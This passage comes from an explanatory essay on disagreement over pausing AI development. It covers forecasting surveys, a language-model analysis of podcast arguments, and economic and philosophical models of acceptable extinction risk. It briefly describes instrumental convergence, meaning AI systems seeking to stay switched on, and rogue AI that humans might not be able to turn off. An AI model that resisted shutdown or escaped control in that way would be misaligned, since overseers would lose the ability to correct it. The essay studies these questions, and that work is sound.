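Some remarks in the study bear on how much risk is acceptable. "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk," one sceptic wrote. Another sceptic said that policy should respond in the same way to a 1% chance and a 25% chance of 60% of humanity dying, because both were "too damn high". Those figures are close to the two groups' median forecasts for a disaster of that size, which were 1% among the sceptics and 32% in the other group. This sceptic could therefore accept the sceptics' forecast and still want much the same policy as the other group.

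In one of the quick questions, participants also estimated the chance that countries would enforce an international agreement by 2030 to halt work on AI capabilities for at least six months. The concerned group put it at 5% and the sceptics at 3%. The median concerned participant put the chance of catastrophe at 9% if the halt happened and 21.75% if it didn't. The median sceptic's figures were 0.09% and 0.10%.

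We can put these answers into the rule for weighing a pause, assuming that the pause causes the whole difference in risk and has no downside except delay. A six-month pause gives up half a year of AI's benefits. On the concerned group's figures, it removes almost 13 percentage points of risk and is worthwhile if the loss from catastrophe exceeds about four years of those benefits. On the sceptics' figures, it removes a hundredth of a percentage point, so the loss has to exceed 5,000 years of benefits. Someone who cares about a very long future might put the loss far above 5,000 years and favour the pause on either forecast. Someone who puts it at 1,000 years would favour the pause on the concerned group's forecast and oppose it on the sceptics'. We can't tell which sceptics would have opposed the pause without knowing how large a loss each had in mind.

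These numbers are rough because participants gave them in about ten minutes, and the researchers calculated the "no pause" estimates from participants' other answers. Most participants also seem to have treated each event as a sign of what kind of world they would be in. A world where rival countries enforce a halt might be more careful in other ways, or might have just had a terrible scare, so the pause's own effect could be smaller or larger than the difference between the estimates.

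### Taking podcast arguments apart

Few people will spend weeks being studied this way. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) instead analysed what people had already said in public. They used almost every episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast from April 2018 to March 2026. Its interviews often last two or three hours. Two language models separately summarised what each guest said about AI's risks and broke it down into conclusions and the premises behind them. A third model compared the results and produced a final version.

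The models sorted every premise into one of five types:

- **factual**, about what is or has been the case
- **forecast**, about what will happen
- **causal**, about what leads to what
- **definitional**, about what a word or category covers
- **evaluative**, about what is good, bad or desirable

They also filled in premises that a guest had left unsaid but that the argument seemed to need.

Next the models paired each of the 87 optimistic conclusions about existential risk with each of the 106 pessimistic ones. After the researchers removed pairs in which both conclusions came from the same person, 9,182 remained. The models labeled 7,526 of these as inconsistent, meaning that nobody could hold both conclusions without contradiction. They then looked for the premises that clashed, and called a clash a *root* if settling the others would not resolve it.

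| Type of premise | Share of root disagreements | Share of all premises |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | 40.1% | 28.6% |
| Forecast | 25.7% | 10.7% |
| Factual | 19.0% | 38.6% |
| Evaluative | 11.1% | 16.6% |

Definitions make up the small remainder. The last column shows the disagreement we would expect if it were spread evenly over everything the guests said. Guests talked about facts more than anything else but didn't often disagree about them. They disagreed far more than expected about what will happen and what causes what, and somewhat less than expected about values.

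Two doctoral students checked 200 of the extracted arguments. Both accepted 196 without reservation, and neither found anything invented. But their check did not cover the later step, in which the models identified clashing premises and classified each clash.

### LeCun and Yampolskiy

One of their examples compares the computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, who never debated each other on the show. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, cites a p(doom) of 99% for Yampolskiy and says that LeCun considers the probability effectively zero.

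LeCun argued that AI will become more capable gradually, so engineers can add safeguards as they go, much as they made turbojets safer over decades. He expected people to develop countermeasures, as they had for earlier technologies, and said they could use good AI systems against any that go rogue. He concluded that the catastrophic risks are overstated and manageable. Yampolskiy compared permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. He said such control would require writing the most complex software ever made and keeping it free of bugs for a century or more while the system modified itself. He added that an existential risk allows no second chance, and concluded that nobody can guarantee permanent safety.

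The models found seven clashes between these arguments, three of them roots:

- Will AI improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up? (forecast)
- Can good AI systems contain rogue ones, so that humanity could recover from a failure? (causal)
- Does the history of countermeasures tell us anything about a risk that allows no second chance? (factual)

The other four follow from the first. They include the dispute over whether turbojets or perpetual motion machines make the better comparison.

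Koçak and colleagues describe this as "not a clash of values" because both men treat extinction as unacceptable. Both surely do, but neither man's argument, as the models extracted it, contains an evaluative premise, spoken or filled in. The agreement is the researchers' own interpretation of two arguments about engineering.

At least one of the clashes may also involve values. Yampolskiy was asking whether anyone can guarantee safety, while LeCun was asking whether people can manage the danger. Airlines manage the danger of crashes without guaranteeing that no plane will ever crash. LeCun could concede that a guarantee is impossible and still think companies should carry on. Yampolskiy could reply that a plane crash kills a few hundred people, whereas AI could kill everyone. The models classified the disagreement over guarantees as causal and factual, but how close to certainty engineers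 must get before building something is a question about acceptable risk.

### When values do show up

The method can detect conflicts over values when speakers express them. Koçak and colleagues also examined arguments about AI companions. Eugenia Kuyda argued on the podcast that conversational AI can reduce loneliness and that developers can improve it by measuring the results. Andrew Huberman was concerned about the growing presence of AI in relationships because he thought human company was preferable. He didn't dispute Kuyda's measurements. The models classified every disagreement between the two as evaluative.

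The contrast is less clear across the whole companionship debate. Evaluative claims made up 33.4% of clashes and 25.6% of premises, but the difference was not statistically significant, and there were only 36 optimistic and 29 pessimistic conclusions. Causal claims were still the largest group of root disagreements, at 42.3%. Only about a quarter of the opposing pairs contradicted each other, compared with 82% for existential risk, which suggests that many guests were arguing about different things.

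A third comparison, on jobs, may be more useful for thinking about a pause. Sam Altman and Ray Dalio agreed that AI will eliminate jobs. Two of their root disagreements were causal: whether the gains will be widely shared and whether the labour market will correct itself. The other two were evaluative, including whether a change that benefits people on average still calls for urgent policy. Dalio had concluded that job losses demand a serious plan, so the comparison had to cover what people should do. LeCun and Yampolskiy's conclusions were about how dangerous AI is and whether anyone can control it. If the models had compared LeCun's and Yampolskiy's views on halting development, they might have found disagreements over values there too. The jobs debate as a whole doesn't prove this, though, since only 6.7% of its root disagreements were evaluative.

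### Do sceptics just not know the arguments?

Field looked at a different possible cause, how much AI experts know about safety research. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and 111 took the survey. They rated their familiarity with ideas from AI safety and how far they agreed with nine statements about AI and its risks.

Many respondents knew little of the safety literature. Only 21% were at least fairly familiar with "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same things, such as staying switched on. People who knew such terms were also more worried. Among those familiar with "scalable oversight", or methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% agreed that we can always just turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of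 the rest.

Respondents tended to see AI either as a tool that humans can control or as an agent that humans may not be able to control. Field suggests that some scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it.

Field's evidence for that is fairly weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and rejecting the claim that catastrophic risks are overstated was 0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. Some of that may come from the safety researchers in the sample, who know the terms from their work and probably chose that work because they were worried. Field also gave participants one of four short readings, three of which warned about advanced technology. None changed people's views by a statistically significant amount. The superforecasters in the adversarial collaboration had read far more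 and stayed close to 0.1%, so unfamiliarity can't explain their scepticism.

The survey included something close to a question about pausing. Field asked when people should build artificial general intelligence, which he defined as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. The choices ran from "never" to "as fast as possible", and most of the safety researchers chose "eventually, but not soon". Respondents also rated, from 1 to 5, how far they agreed that we can always turn off a badly behaved AI. Those who wanted artificial general intelligence soon averaged 3.4, and those who never wanted it averaged 1.8. So preferences about speed go along with beliefs about control. The beliefs may produce the preferences, or people who want AI soon may find it easier to believe that they could switch it off.

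Two other answers in the survey show that people can think the danger is low and still care about it. 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both.

### Agreeing about extinction, disagreeing about a 2% chance of it

Suppose two people both call human extinction unacceptable, but one would accept a 2% chance of it in return for cures for most diseases and much longer lives, while the other wouldn't accept that chance for anything. They might agree on every premise about whether engineers can control AI, so comparing their views on that question wouldn't reveal their disagreement. They differ over how much risk to accept, which we can't infer from their agreement that extinction would be terrible.

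A disagreement about forecasts can also hide such a difference. As in the earlier substitution tests, an optimist who opposes a pause might change her mind if she either adopted a pessimist's probability or counted the loss as much larger. On a podcast she would probably argue that the risk is tiny without saying how large a loss she had in mind. Anyone analysing the transcript would then record only a disagreement about forecasts.

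Values account for 11.1% of root disagreements by count, but their share of the dispute over policy may differ. One evaluative premise could decide whether somebody supports a pause, while a dozen causal premises make no difference.

Koçak and colleagues anticipate part of this objection. They found that speakers left 42.5% of evaluative premises unsaid, a higher share than for any other type, and they acknowledge that a critic could accuse them of mistaking silence for agreement. They reply that the models recover unspoken premises, so these values still enter the analysis. They add that participants had months to reveal hidden values in the adversarial collaboration, which still traced the disagreement to causal models and forecasts.

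The first reply works only for values that an argument needs. The models fill gaps by adding premises that make the speaker's argument coherent. "The risks are overstated" is a coherent conclusion without any premise about how much risk is worth running, so there is no gap for the models to fill.

The second reply treats the collaboration as a test it wasn't designed to be. Its organisers asked participants to look for things that would change their probability of catastrophe. Learning that an opponent would willingly accept a 2% risk wouldn't change anyone's probability, so it couldn't count as a crux, however much it mattered for policy. Both studies do support a narrower claim, that people disagree about how dangerous AI is mainly because they disagree about how it will develop and whether people can control it.

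Even there, values and forecasts can be hard to tell apart. In another comparison, one premise of the investor Marc Andreessen's case against existential risk was that extraordinary claims require extraordinary proof. The models labelled it evaluative, although it sets a standard of evidence and not a view of which outcomes are desirable. Koçak and colleagues admit that their scheme doesn't separate disputes about the world from disputes about what justifies a belief. Some of the 11.1% may therefore concern standards of proof, which can themselves depend on values because of inductive risk.

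The choice of participants also matters. Fridman's guests mostly have something technical to say, and his questions encourage them to say it. Field surveyed machine learning researchers, about a tenth of whom replied. People in such groups may well have more similar values than the public, most of whom would bear the risk without helping to build the technology.

Rosenberg and colleagues chose their participants by forecast, so they were bound to find a gap in forecasts. A person who puts the risk at 15% and would accept it for faster cures would have counted as "concerned", alongside people who want AI companies to stop. The sceptic who found even a 1% risk far too high was in the other group. To learn what divides supporters and opponents of a pause, researchers would have to recruit people by their position on a particular proposal and ask them how likely they think catastrophe is, how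 much the pause would reduce that likelihood and how much risk they would accept.

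## How much extinction risk would economic models accept for growth and longer lives?

Economists can estimate how much risk people would accept without asking them about AI. People pay extra for safer cars and want higher wages for dangerous jobs, and governments use such choices to put a dollar value on preventing a death. The rule for weighing a pause let each person choose a number for the loss from catastrophe. *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023, journal version 2024), by the Stanford growth economist Charles Jones, instead bases that loss on the value US policymakers place on a life, and calculates how large a chance of extinction faster growth could justify. Jones called the yearly risks in his simple model "completely made up", so the paper is most useful for showing what changes the answer.

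### One more year of AI

US agencies value an average life at about $10 million. For a 40-year-old with 40 years left, that is $250,000 for each remaining year. The average American consumes about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth roughly six years of consumption.

In Jones's simple model, a society chooses how many years to run an advanced AI. Each year raises everyone's consumption by a rate *g* and carries a probability *δ* of killing everyone. Suppose *g* is 10% and *δ* is 1%. Running the AI for one more year then raises consumption by 10% in every later year of life, but carries a 1% chance of losing those years. Each year of life is worth six years of consumption, so the expected loss is equivalent to 6% of consumption. The gain is larger, so the society should carry on.

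As people get richer, though, an extra dollar matters less to them, and a year of life becomes worth more years of consumption. The society should stop when the expected loss has caught up with the gain:

**v(c\*) = g / δ**

Here *v* is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, and *c\** is the level of consumption at which to stop using the AI. With 10% growth and a 1% yearly risk, the society should stop when a year of life is worth ten years of consumption. If the yearly risk is 2%, the expected loss at today's standard of living is already 12%, more than the 10% growth, so the society should never switch the AI on. Population size and the discount rate, which is the yearly rate at which future benefits and harms are given less weight, cancel out because Jones treats all the growth and all the risk as arriving at once.

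### When more wealth stops helping

The time *v* takes to rise from six to ten depends on the *risk aversion coefficient*, γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people consume more. When γ is 1, every doubling of consumption improves life by the same amount, without limit, but when γ is above 1, there is a limit to how much extra consumption can improve life.

Jones sets the value of being dead at zero and adjusts the scale so that a year of life is worth six years of consumption today. If we call today's consumption 1, the value of a year of life at consumption *c* is 7 − 1/*c* when γ = 2. That gives 6 for life today, 6.5 if consumption doubles, and 6.99 if it grows a hundredfold. However rich people become, the value cannot exceed 7, which is a sixth more than today's. For γ = 3 the ceiling is 6.5.

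| γ | Consumption when the AI is switched off | Years of AI at 1% yearly risk | Total extinction risk | Years of AI at 2% yearly risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55 times today's | 40 | 33% | 0 |
| 2 | 1.57 times today's | 4.5 | 4% | 0 |
| 3 | 1.27 times today's | 2.4 | 2% | 0 |

At a 1% yearly risk of extinction, raising γ from 1 to 2 cuts the acceptable overall chance of extinction from one in three to one in 25. At a 2% yearly risk, γ makes no difference, because the value of a year of life starts at six whatever γ is, and that is already too high for the risk to be worth taking.

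People with the same forecast and the same γ can also disagree because their incomes differ. With γ = 2, someone who consumes half the US average values a year of life at only 2.5 years of consumption, and by Jones's rule should want about five years of AI even at a 2% yearly risk. Someone who consumes twice the average values a year of life at 13 years of consumption and should refuse even a 1% risk. In *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, an article from Stanford's economic policy institute (SIEPR), Jones suggested that poorer countries might be more willing to take the gamble for this reason. He also worried that the entrepreneurs building AI may tolerate more risk than the average person.

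### Longer lives

AI might also cure diseases, and Jones's second model allows for that. The society now makes a single choice. It can do without the AI forever, with 2% growth and a death rate of 1% a year, which corresponds to a life expectancy of 100. Or it can adopt the AI and face a one-time chance that everybody dies immediately. If they survive, growth rises to 10% and the death rate may fall by half. The two options are equally good at the risk cutoff:

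**δ\* = 1 − (welfare without AI / welfare with safe AI)**

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

The third column of cutoffs is for a "singularity" in which AI makes everyone infinitely rich overnight. For γ = 2, the singularity raises the cutoff only from 4.9% to 7.1%, because a few decades of 10% growth would already bring people close to the ceiling on utility, and even ordinary growth would get them there eventually. At γ = 1 or below, infinite wealth would be worth any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds that unappealing and notes that much of economics uses values above 1.

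When γ is 2 or 3, halving the death rate raises the acceptable risk far more than infinite wealth does. Jones explains that deaths from disease and deaths from AI are "in the same units". A person who avoids dying of cancer gains years of life, which is also what she would lose if AI killed her, and the value of those years isn't capped the way the value of extra consumption is. In the model, the future counts for 2% less each year. Half of that comes from discounting, after an adjustment for births, and half from the chance of dying. If AI halves the death rate, the total falls to 1.5%, and the future becomes a third more valuable even if nobody gets richer. A 75% chance of something a third better is worth the same as what people have now, so the health gain alone justifies a risk of about 25%, which is close to the cutoffs in the table.

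This is an optimistic assumption about medicine, since the halved death rate implies a life expectancy of 200. Because Jones holds the birth rate fixed, the lower death rate also makes the population grow faster forever, and his planner counts the additional people as a benefit. In *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model*, the blogger harsimony (2024) reworks the second model and shows that the acceptable risk depends heavily on how those people are counted. If AI raises population growth from 1% to 2% a year, the acceptable risk is 52% when every additional person counts equally, 36% when welfare rises with the logarithm of population, and 8% when additional people add value even more slowly. Nick Bostrom's models of when to launch superintelligence, by contrast, focus mainly on people who are already alive.

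### Caring more about the future

A person who discounts the future less has more to lose from extinction, but in Jones's model this lowers the risk she would accept only if AI doesn't change the death rate. In that case, when he lowers the discount rate from 1% to −0.45% (the figure is net of births, so it can be negative), the cutoff for a singularity falls from 7.1% to 3.1% for γ = 2, and from 2.6% to 0.9% for γ = 3. The cutoff approaches zero as the total yearly rate at which the future loses weight approaches zero.

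If AI also halves the death rate, the same change raises the cutoff from 30.4% to 91.2% for γ = 2. The future now loses 0.55% of its weight each year without AI and 0.05% with it. Because the second rate is an eleventh of the first, the future with AI is worth about eleven times as much, and a planner would accept a 90% chance of extinction to get it. Jones presents this result as a surprise, but it could also be a reason to distrust the model in this range, where a permanent half-percentage-point difference in the death rate outweighs almost anything else.

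Economists had a similar dispute about climate change. The Stern Review, written for the British government in 2006, called for deep and immediate cuts in emissions, while William Nordhaus's model favoured a gradual start. Stern discounted future welfare by only 0.1% a year, to allow for the chance that humanity would not survive, and used a γ of 1. Nordhaus used 1.5% and a γ of 2. In a 2007 article in the Journal of Economic Literature, Nordhaus put Stern's two values into his own model, and the carbon price it recommended for the near future rose roughly tenfold, to about the level Stern's analysis implied. This substitution test showed that most of the gap came from discounting, not climate science.

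Nordhaus then kept Stern's 0.1% discount rate but raised γ to about 3, so that the model again matched the returns people earn on investments. The carbon price fell almost to its original level. So the low discount rate produced Stern's result only with a low γ.

Nordhaus thought that discounting should fit how people actually save and invest, which makes it partly a factual question, while Stern considered it an ethical one. The same ambiguity applies to γ in the AI models. Economists estimate it from how people behave with their own money, but someone could accept every estimate and still deny that governments should use it to decide how much risk to take with humanity's survival.

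### The cutoffs and the forecasts

In the 2023 adversarial collaboration, the sceptics ended with a median forecast of 0.12% and the concerned group with 20%. We can compare these forecasts with Jones's cutoffs, although they refer to different events. In Jones's second model, the risk is that everybody dies as soon as society adopts the AI. The participants were forecasting an existential catastrophe before 2100, which need not kill everyone. Their forecasts also allow for the possibility that nobody builds such an AI, whereas Jones's risk applies only once society adopts it.

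A risk of 0.12% is below every cutoff in Jones's tables. The lowest in the table above is 1.9%, about sixteen times as high. More risk aversion would not easily bring the cutoff down to 0.12%, since even γ = 10, with 10% growth and no health gains, gives a cutoff of about 0.14%. A lower discount rate could, but for γ = 3 it would have to drop from 2% a year to about 0.08%. So a sceptic who accepts Jones's framework would go ahead whatever her attitude to risk, unless she barely discounts the future.

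At a 20% extinction risk, the decision depends on γ and on how much AI lowers the death rate. If AI brings only faster growth, a planner with γ near 1 goes ahead and a planner with γ of 2 or 3 refuses. If AI also halves the death rate, all three go ahead. The death rate has to fall by about 31% for the risk to be acceptable at γ = 2, and by about 37% at γ = 3. Two members of the concerned group could therefore agree on the danger and on how to value it, but reach opposite conclusions because one expects larger medical gains from AI.

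### Waiting instead of refusing

Jones's cutoffs compare using AI with never using it. A temporary pause is a third option, because it delays the cures and the growth without giving them up. Jones acknowledges that waiting may be best while safety research lowers the risk, and that his calculations would apply once the risk can't be reduced further.

Tom Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma'*, a forum post named after Jones's paper, extended Jones's simple model. Houlden first let the economy grow at 2% a year without AI, where Jones had assumed no growth. With γ at 1.01, 10% growth with AI and a 1% yearly risk of extinction, this change cut the time a planner would run the AI from 37 years to 15.

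He then added a six-month pause that lowers the yearly risk from 1% to 0.95% or 0.9%, with AI delivering 30% growth once running. In most of his cases the pause did more harm than good. It helped only when γ was low and either the discount rate was also low or the pause lowered the risk to 0.9%. The best case improved the value of the future by 3.27%, and the losses were around 0.4%. Planners with a higher γ are more cautious about risk and, in this model, switch the AI off after a few years anyway, so there is less risk for the pause to remove.

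Houlden also looked for the best length of pause if the yearly risk falls by 10% or 20% for each year of waiting. In his original table, the best choice was often not to pause. In August 2025 he added a note saying that a coding error had affected the table and that, with new code, a pause is worthwhile for some settings. The original table is therefore poor evidence against pausing.

Jones's second model gives pauses a better chance, because all the risk comes at once. Suppose AI would raise growth to 10% and halve the death rate, and the risk is 20%. All of Jones's planners prefer that gamble to never having AI. Now let them wait five years, with ordinary growth and ordinary death rates, and then take the same gamble at a lower risk. Working this through with Jones's other numbers gives the reduction that would make the wait worthwhile:

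| γ | Smallest worthwhile reduction from 20% |
|---|---|
| 1.01 | 3.9 percentage points |
| 2 | 1.3 percentage points |
| 3 | 1.0 percentage point |

With γ = 2, a planner who would accept a 20% chance of extinction rather than go without AI would still wait five years to reduce that chance to 18.7%. If the risk started at 0.12%, none of these planners would wait five years, even to eliminate it.

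The forecast therefore matters more for this pause than for the choice between AI now and AI never. If the pause removes a fifth of the risk and its only downside is delay, a planner who puts extinction risk at 20% favours it and one who puts it at 0.12% opposes it, under any of the three values of γ. This result depends on Jones's discounting and on the assumption that a pause would remove a fifth of the risk.

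### Is extinction worse than everybody dying separately?

In Jones's model, a 10% chance that everyone dies is as bad as the certain death of a tenth of the population, because each person faces a 10% chance of death either way. Jones points out that many people would not consider these equally bad, and that their view could lead to lower cutoffs for acceptable extinction risk.

If extinction counts as ten times worse than the same number of separate deaths, the cutoff for γ = 2 and 10% growth falls from 4.9% to about 0.5%. In the case where AI also halves the death rate, the cutoff falls from 29% to about 4%. A planner who put the risk at 20% would now refuse the gamble in both cases, while one who put it at 0.12% would still accept.

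The economists Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner get much lower cutoffs than Jones in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2026). They assume that a safe AI would raise growth from 1.75% to 30% a year, and they discount the future at 3%. With γ at 1.5, their preferred value, they would accept an immediate extinction risk of at most 0.28% (one passage misprints this as 0.0028%). With γ at 1 the cutoff is 45%, and with γ at 2 it is about 0.001%, far below even the sceptics' 0.12%.

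Most of the difference from Jones comes from the value of a year of life. Growiec and Prettner give life zero value when consumption is at bare subsistence. Their results suggest that they put today's consumption at about 47,000 times that level. For γ = 1.5, this makes a year of life worth about 430 years of consumption, or about $17 million for an average American. Replacing the 430 with Jones's figure of six, and changing nothing else, raises the 0.28% cutoff to about 16%.

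Jones's number is the better guide to what people will pay to avoid their own deaths, because it comes from values that governments already use. The much higher number would need a different justification, perhaps that humanity's survival is worth more than the sum of individual lives. Growiec and Prettner mention an evolutionary argument of this kind, that natural selection should favour more caution about risks everyone shares than about equal risks that strike people separately. They also warn that it isn't clear whether a γ estimated from how individuals spread their spending over time applies to humanity's willingness to risk extinction.

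Distinguishing extinction from individual death doesn't always favour caution, though. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, found that having children can partly or fully offset the risk of one's own death, but not the risk that the whole species dies. Extinction risk therefore always adds to the discount rate, so people who take it seriously become more impatient and have less reason to invest in preventing it.

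Discounting also has a strange effect on the cutoffs. The planner who refuses an immediate extinction risk of 0.3% would accept certain extinction if it came at least 196 years after AI takes over, because at a discount rate of 3% a year, everything after that date carries only about 0.28% of the weight of the whole future. Someone who thinks our descendants' lives matter as much as ours will reject this, and will probably not trust the 0.28% cutoff either.

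### Paying to make AI safer

In a later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes that companies will develop AI and works out how much to spend on making it less dangerous. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each American, more than a year's economic output per person. He compares this with Covid-19, when the United States gave up about 4% of its output in response to a disease with a death rate of about 0.3%.

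How much a country should spend also depends on how much the spending reduces the risk. In the main case, the extinction risk is 1% and arrives after ten years. Spending can eliminate at most half of that risk, and spending a full year's output would eliminate a quarter. The best policy is to spend 15.8% of output every year for the decade, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. This calculation counts only people already alive.

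Nobody knows the right inputs, so Jones ran ten million simulations with risks between 0% and 2% and a wide range of assumptions about how well spending reduces them. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of output. It was at least 1% in about 65% of the simulations and zero in 33%, mostly because the risk was very small or spending did little to reduce it.

Growiec and Prettner consider a larger danger, a 10% chance of immediate extinction. With γ at 1, their planner would give up 87.5% of consumption every year, forever, to remove it. At higher values of γ, the planner would either give up almost all consumption or prefer not to build the AI at all.

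The sceptics' forecast of 0.12% settles how much to spend on AI safety less clearly than it settled the choice between AI and no AI. If we put it into Jones's main case, the best amount to spend is zero. If we also count one future generation, equal in size to the present population and living better and longer lives, the best amount rises to several per cent of output a year. Two sceptics who agree on the forecast and would both go ahead with AI could therefore still disagree about whether to spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on making it safe, if only one of them counts people who have not been born.

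## How does the answer change with whose lives and which futures count?

In 2003 the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that a slightly better chance of survival could justify delaying technology by millions of years. His paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026) presents models in which the best delay before launching AI far more capable than humans is often a few years, or none. He still thinks such an AI could kill everyone. The answers differ mainly because in 2003 he counted everyone who might ever live, whereas the 2026 models include only people who are already alive.

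The first approach takes an *impersonal view*, where the lives of people who may never exist also count when we compare outcomes. The second takes a *person-affecting view*, where we judge a choice by its effects on people who already exist or will exist whatever we choose.

### Ten million years for one percentage point

Nick Bostrom's 2003 paper *Astronomical Waste* begins with an argument for colonising space quickly. A civilisation that spread through space could use the energy of stars to support enormous numbers of people, and until it does, that energy goes to waste. On his conservative figures, each second of delay means the loss of about a hundred trillion potential lives.

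But the stars will last for billions of years. If the usable future is a billion years long, a delay of ten million years loses 1% of it, while extinction loses all of it. Cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would therefore justify a delay of about ten million years. Bostrom thought it would justify an even longer delay, and concluded that utilitarians should put reducing existential risk before anything else.

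In the rule for weighing a pause, this means counting the loss from catastrophe as at least a billion years of benefit. A five-year pause with no other downsides is then worthwhile if it lowers the risk by more than five chances in a billion.

The argument relies on the idea that extinction is much worse than the deaths it involves. Derek Parfit defended this in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) by comparing peace, a war that kills 99% of humanity, and a war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was far greater than the difference between peace and the smaller war, because survivors could rebuild and humanity might still have a very long history ahead. Someone with a person-affecting view can reply that people who never exist don't miss anything.

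Whether future people count matters even if humanity never leaves Earth. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the Swedish mathematician Häggström (2025) considers a one-in-a-million chance that an AI product kills everyone. That is 8,000 expected deaths if only the eight billion people now alive count, and 10 billion if the 10 million billion people who might yet live on this planet also count.

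All these figures assume that humanity would have a long future if it survived AI. If some other danger carried a 1% chance of extinction every year, humanity could expect to last about a century, so it would not have ten million years to trade. Bostrom's 2003 argument works only if the dangers eventually fall to almost nothing. A well-behaved superintelligence could bring this about by protecting people from other dangers, which is also a reason not to wait forever.

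### Surgery for a fatal condition

In the 2026 paper, Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky heart surgery for a patient who will otherwise die. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks a superintelligence could cure diseases and reverse ageing.

His simplest model asks whether to launch now or never. The average person alive today has about 40 years left. If medicine kept everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, the average would be around 1,400 years. Let *x* be the chance that the launch immediately kills everyone. Launching raises life expectancy if

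**(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40**

which means that *x* must be below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. If AI adds only 20 years, so that people have 60 left instead of 40, the cutoff is 1 − 40/60, or 33%. Better lives raise the cutoff further:

| Years left after a successful launch | Life as good as now | Twice as good | Ten times as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 | 97.1% | 98.6% | 99.7% |
| 60 | 33.3% | 66.7% | 93.3% |

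The drop from 97% to 33% comes entirely from a less optimistic view of medicine.

Discounting also lowers the cutoff a lot. With a yearly death rate *m* and a discount rate of 3%, the value of the years a person has left is 1/(*m* + 0.03). That is about 18 discounted years for someone with 40 years left and about 33 for someone with 1,400, so the cutoff becomes 1 − 18/33, or about 44%. It falls because most of the extra centuries are too far away to count for much, while the next few decades, which the launch puts at risk, keep most of their value.

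Bostrom doesn't think any of these cutoffs settles whether to launch. He told a reader who objected to the 97% figure that calling such a risk "acceptable" would be highly misleading, because the model shows only that launching raises life expectancy at risks up to that level. In the discussion under the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he added that he wouldn't endorse the person-affecting view all things considered. He sees it as one part of a more complicated ethics and thinks its implications are worth working out.

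In his other models, the planner can wait while safety research lowers the risk. The table gives the best delay if the risk falls by a tenth of its current level each year. Each row adds an assumption to those in the row above.

| What the planner takes into account | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life only | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
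| 3% discounting | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| Life twice as good after AI | No delay | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| Extra years worth less and less | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

At a starting risk of 5%, all four planners launch immediately. Discounting lengthens the wait here because it reduces the value placed on life after AI. If life after AI would be much better than life now, discounting can shorten the wait instead, because an impatient person wants the better life sooner. Making life after AI a thousand times better changes little, though, because once it is good enough, a planner cares mostly about the chance of reaching it.

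The last row uses a risk aversion coefficient of 0.26, which Bostrom takes from research on how people value years of life. He points out that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining years and dying immediately, and his planner would refuse it too. But without discounting, a planner with this coefficient and 40 years left would accept a coin flip between living another 103 years and dying now. Many people would surely refuse that as well. A higher coefficient would be needed to represent them, and they would generally wait longer than the table suggests.

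### When to stop waiting

A simpler rule makes it easier to see how the choice of lives affects the answer. Let *p* be the probability that a launch today kills everyone, *k* the yearly rate at which safety research lowers *p*, and *m* the yearly chance that whoever we are counting dies before the launch. We ignore the value of life before AI, so only the chance of reaching a successful launch matters.

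Another year of waiting lowers the risk by about *k* × *p*. The chance of success was 1 − *p*, so it rises by a proportion of *k* × *p*/(1 − *p*). Meanwhile a proportion *m* is lost. Waiting is therefore worthwhile as long as

**k × p / (1 − p) > m**

and the time to launch is when *p* has fallen to *m*/(*m* + *k*).

Suppose the risk starts at 40% and falls by 10% of its current level each year. If we count people now alive, *m* is their death rate, about 2.5% a year. Waiting the first year removes 4 points of risk and raises the chance of success from 60% to 64%. That is a proportional gain of 6.7%, well above 2.5%, so waiting is clearly better. The gain shrinks as the risk falls, and it reaches 2.5% when the risk is 20%, after about 7 years.

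If we count only whether humanity eventually reaches a good future, individual deaths don't matter, because new people replace those who die. The danger in waiting is that something else wipes out humanity first. If the chance of that is 0.1% a year, waiting is worthwhile until the risk from AI falls to about 1%, which takes about 37 years.

| Launch | Risk at launch | Chance that a person now alive reaches a successful launch | Chance that humanity does |
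|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 40% | 60% | 60% |
| After 7 years | 20% | 67% | 79% |
| After 37 years | 1% | 39% | 95% |

The two planners agree on how dangerous AI is and how fast research makes it safer. In a substitution test, swapping their forecasts therefore changes nothing, but swapping the lives they count turns a 7-year wait into a 37-year one. By the time the second planner launches, about 60% of the people now alive will have died of causes other than AI.

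Ignoring life before AI hardly affects the first planner. Bostrom includes it in his formula, and she would then wait only three or four months longer. Ignoring it could matter more to the second planner, because if humanity could have a long and good future without superintelligence, a planner who cares about that future has less reason to risk it.

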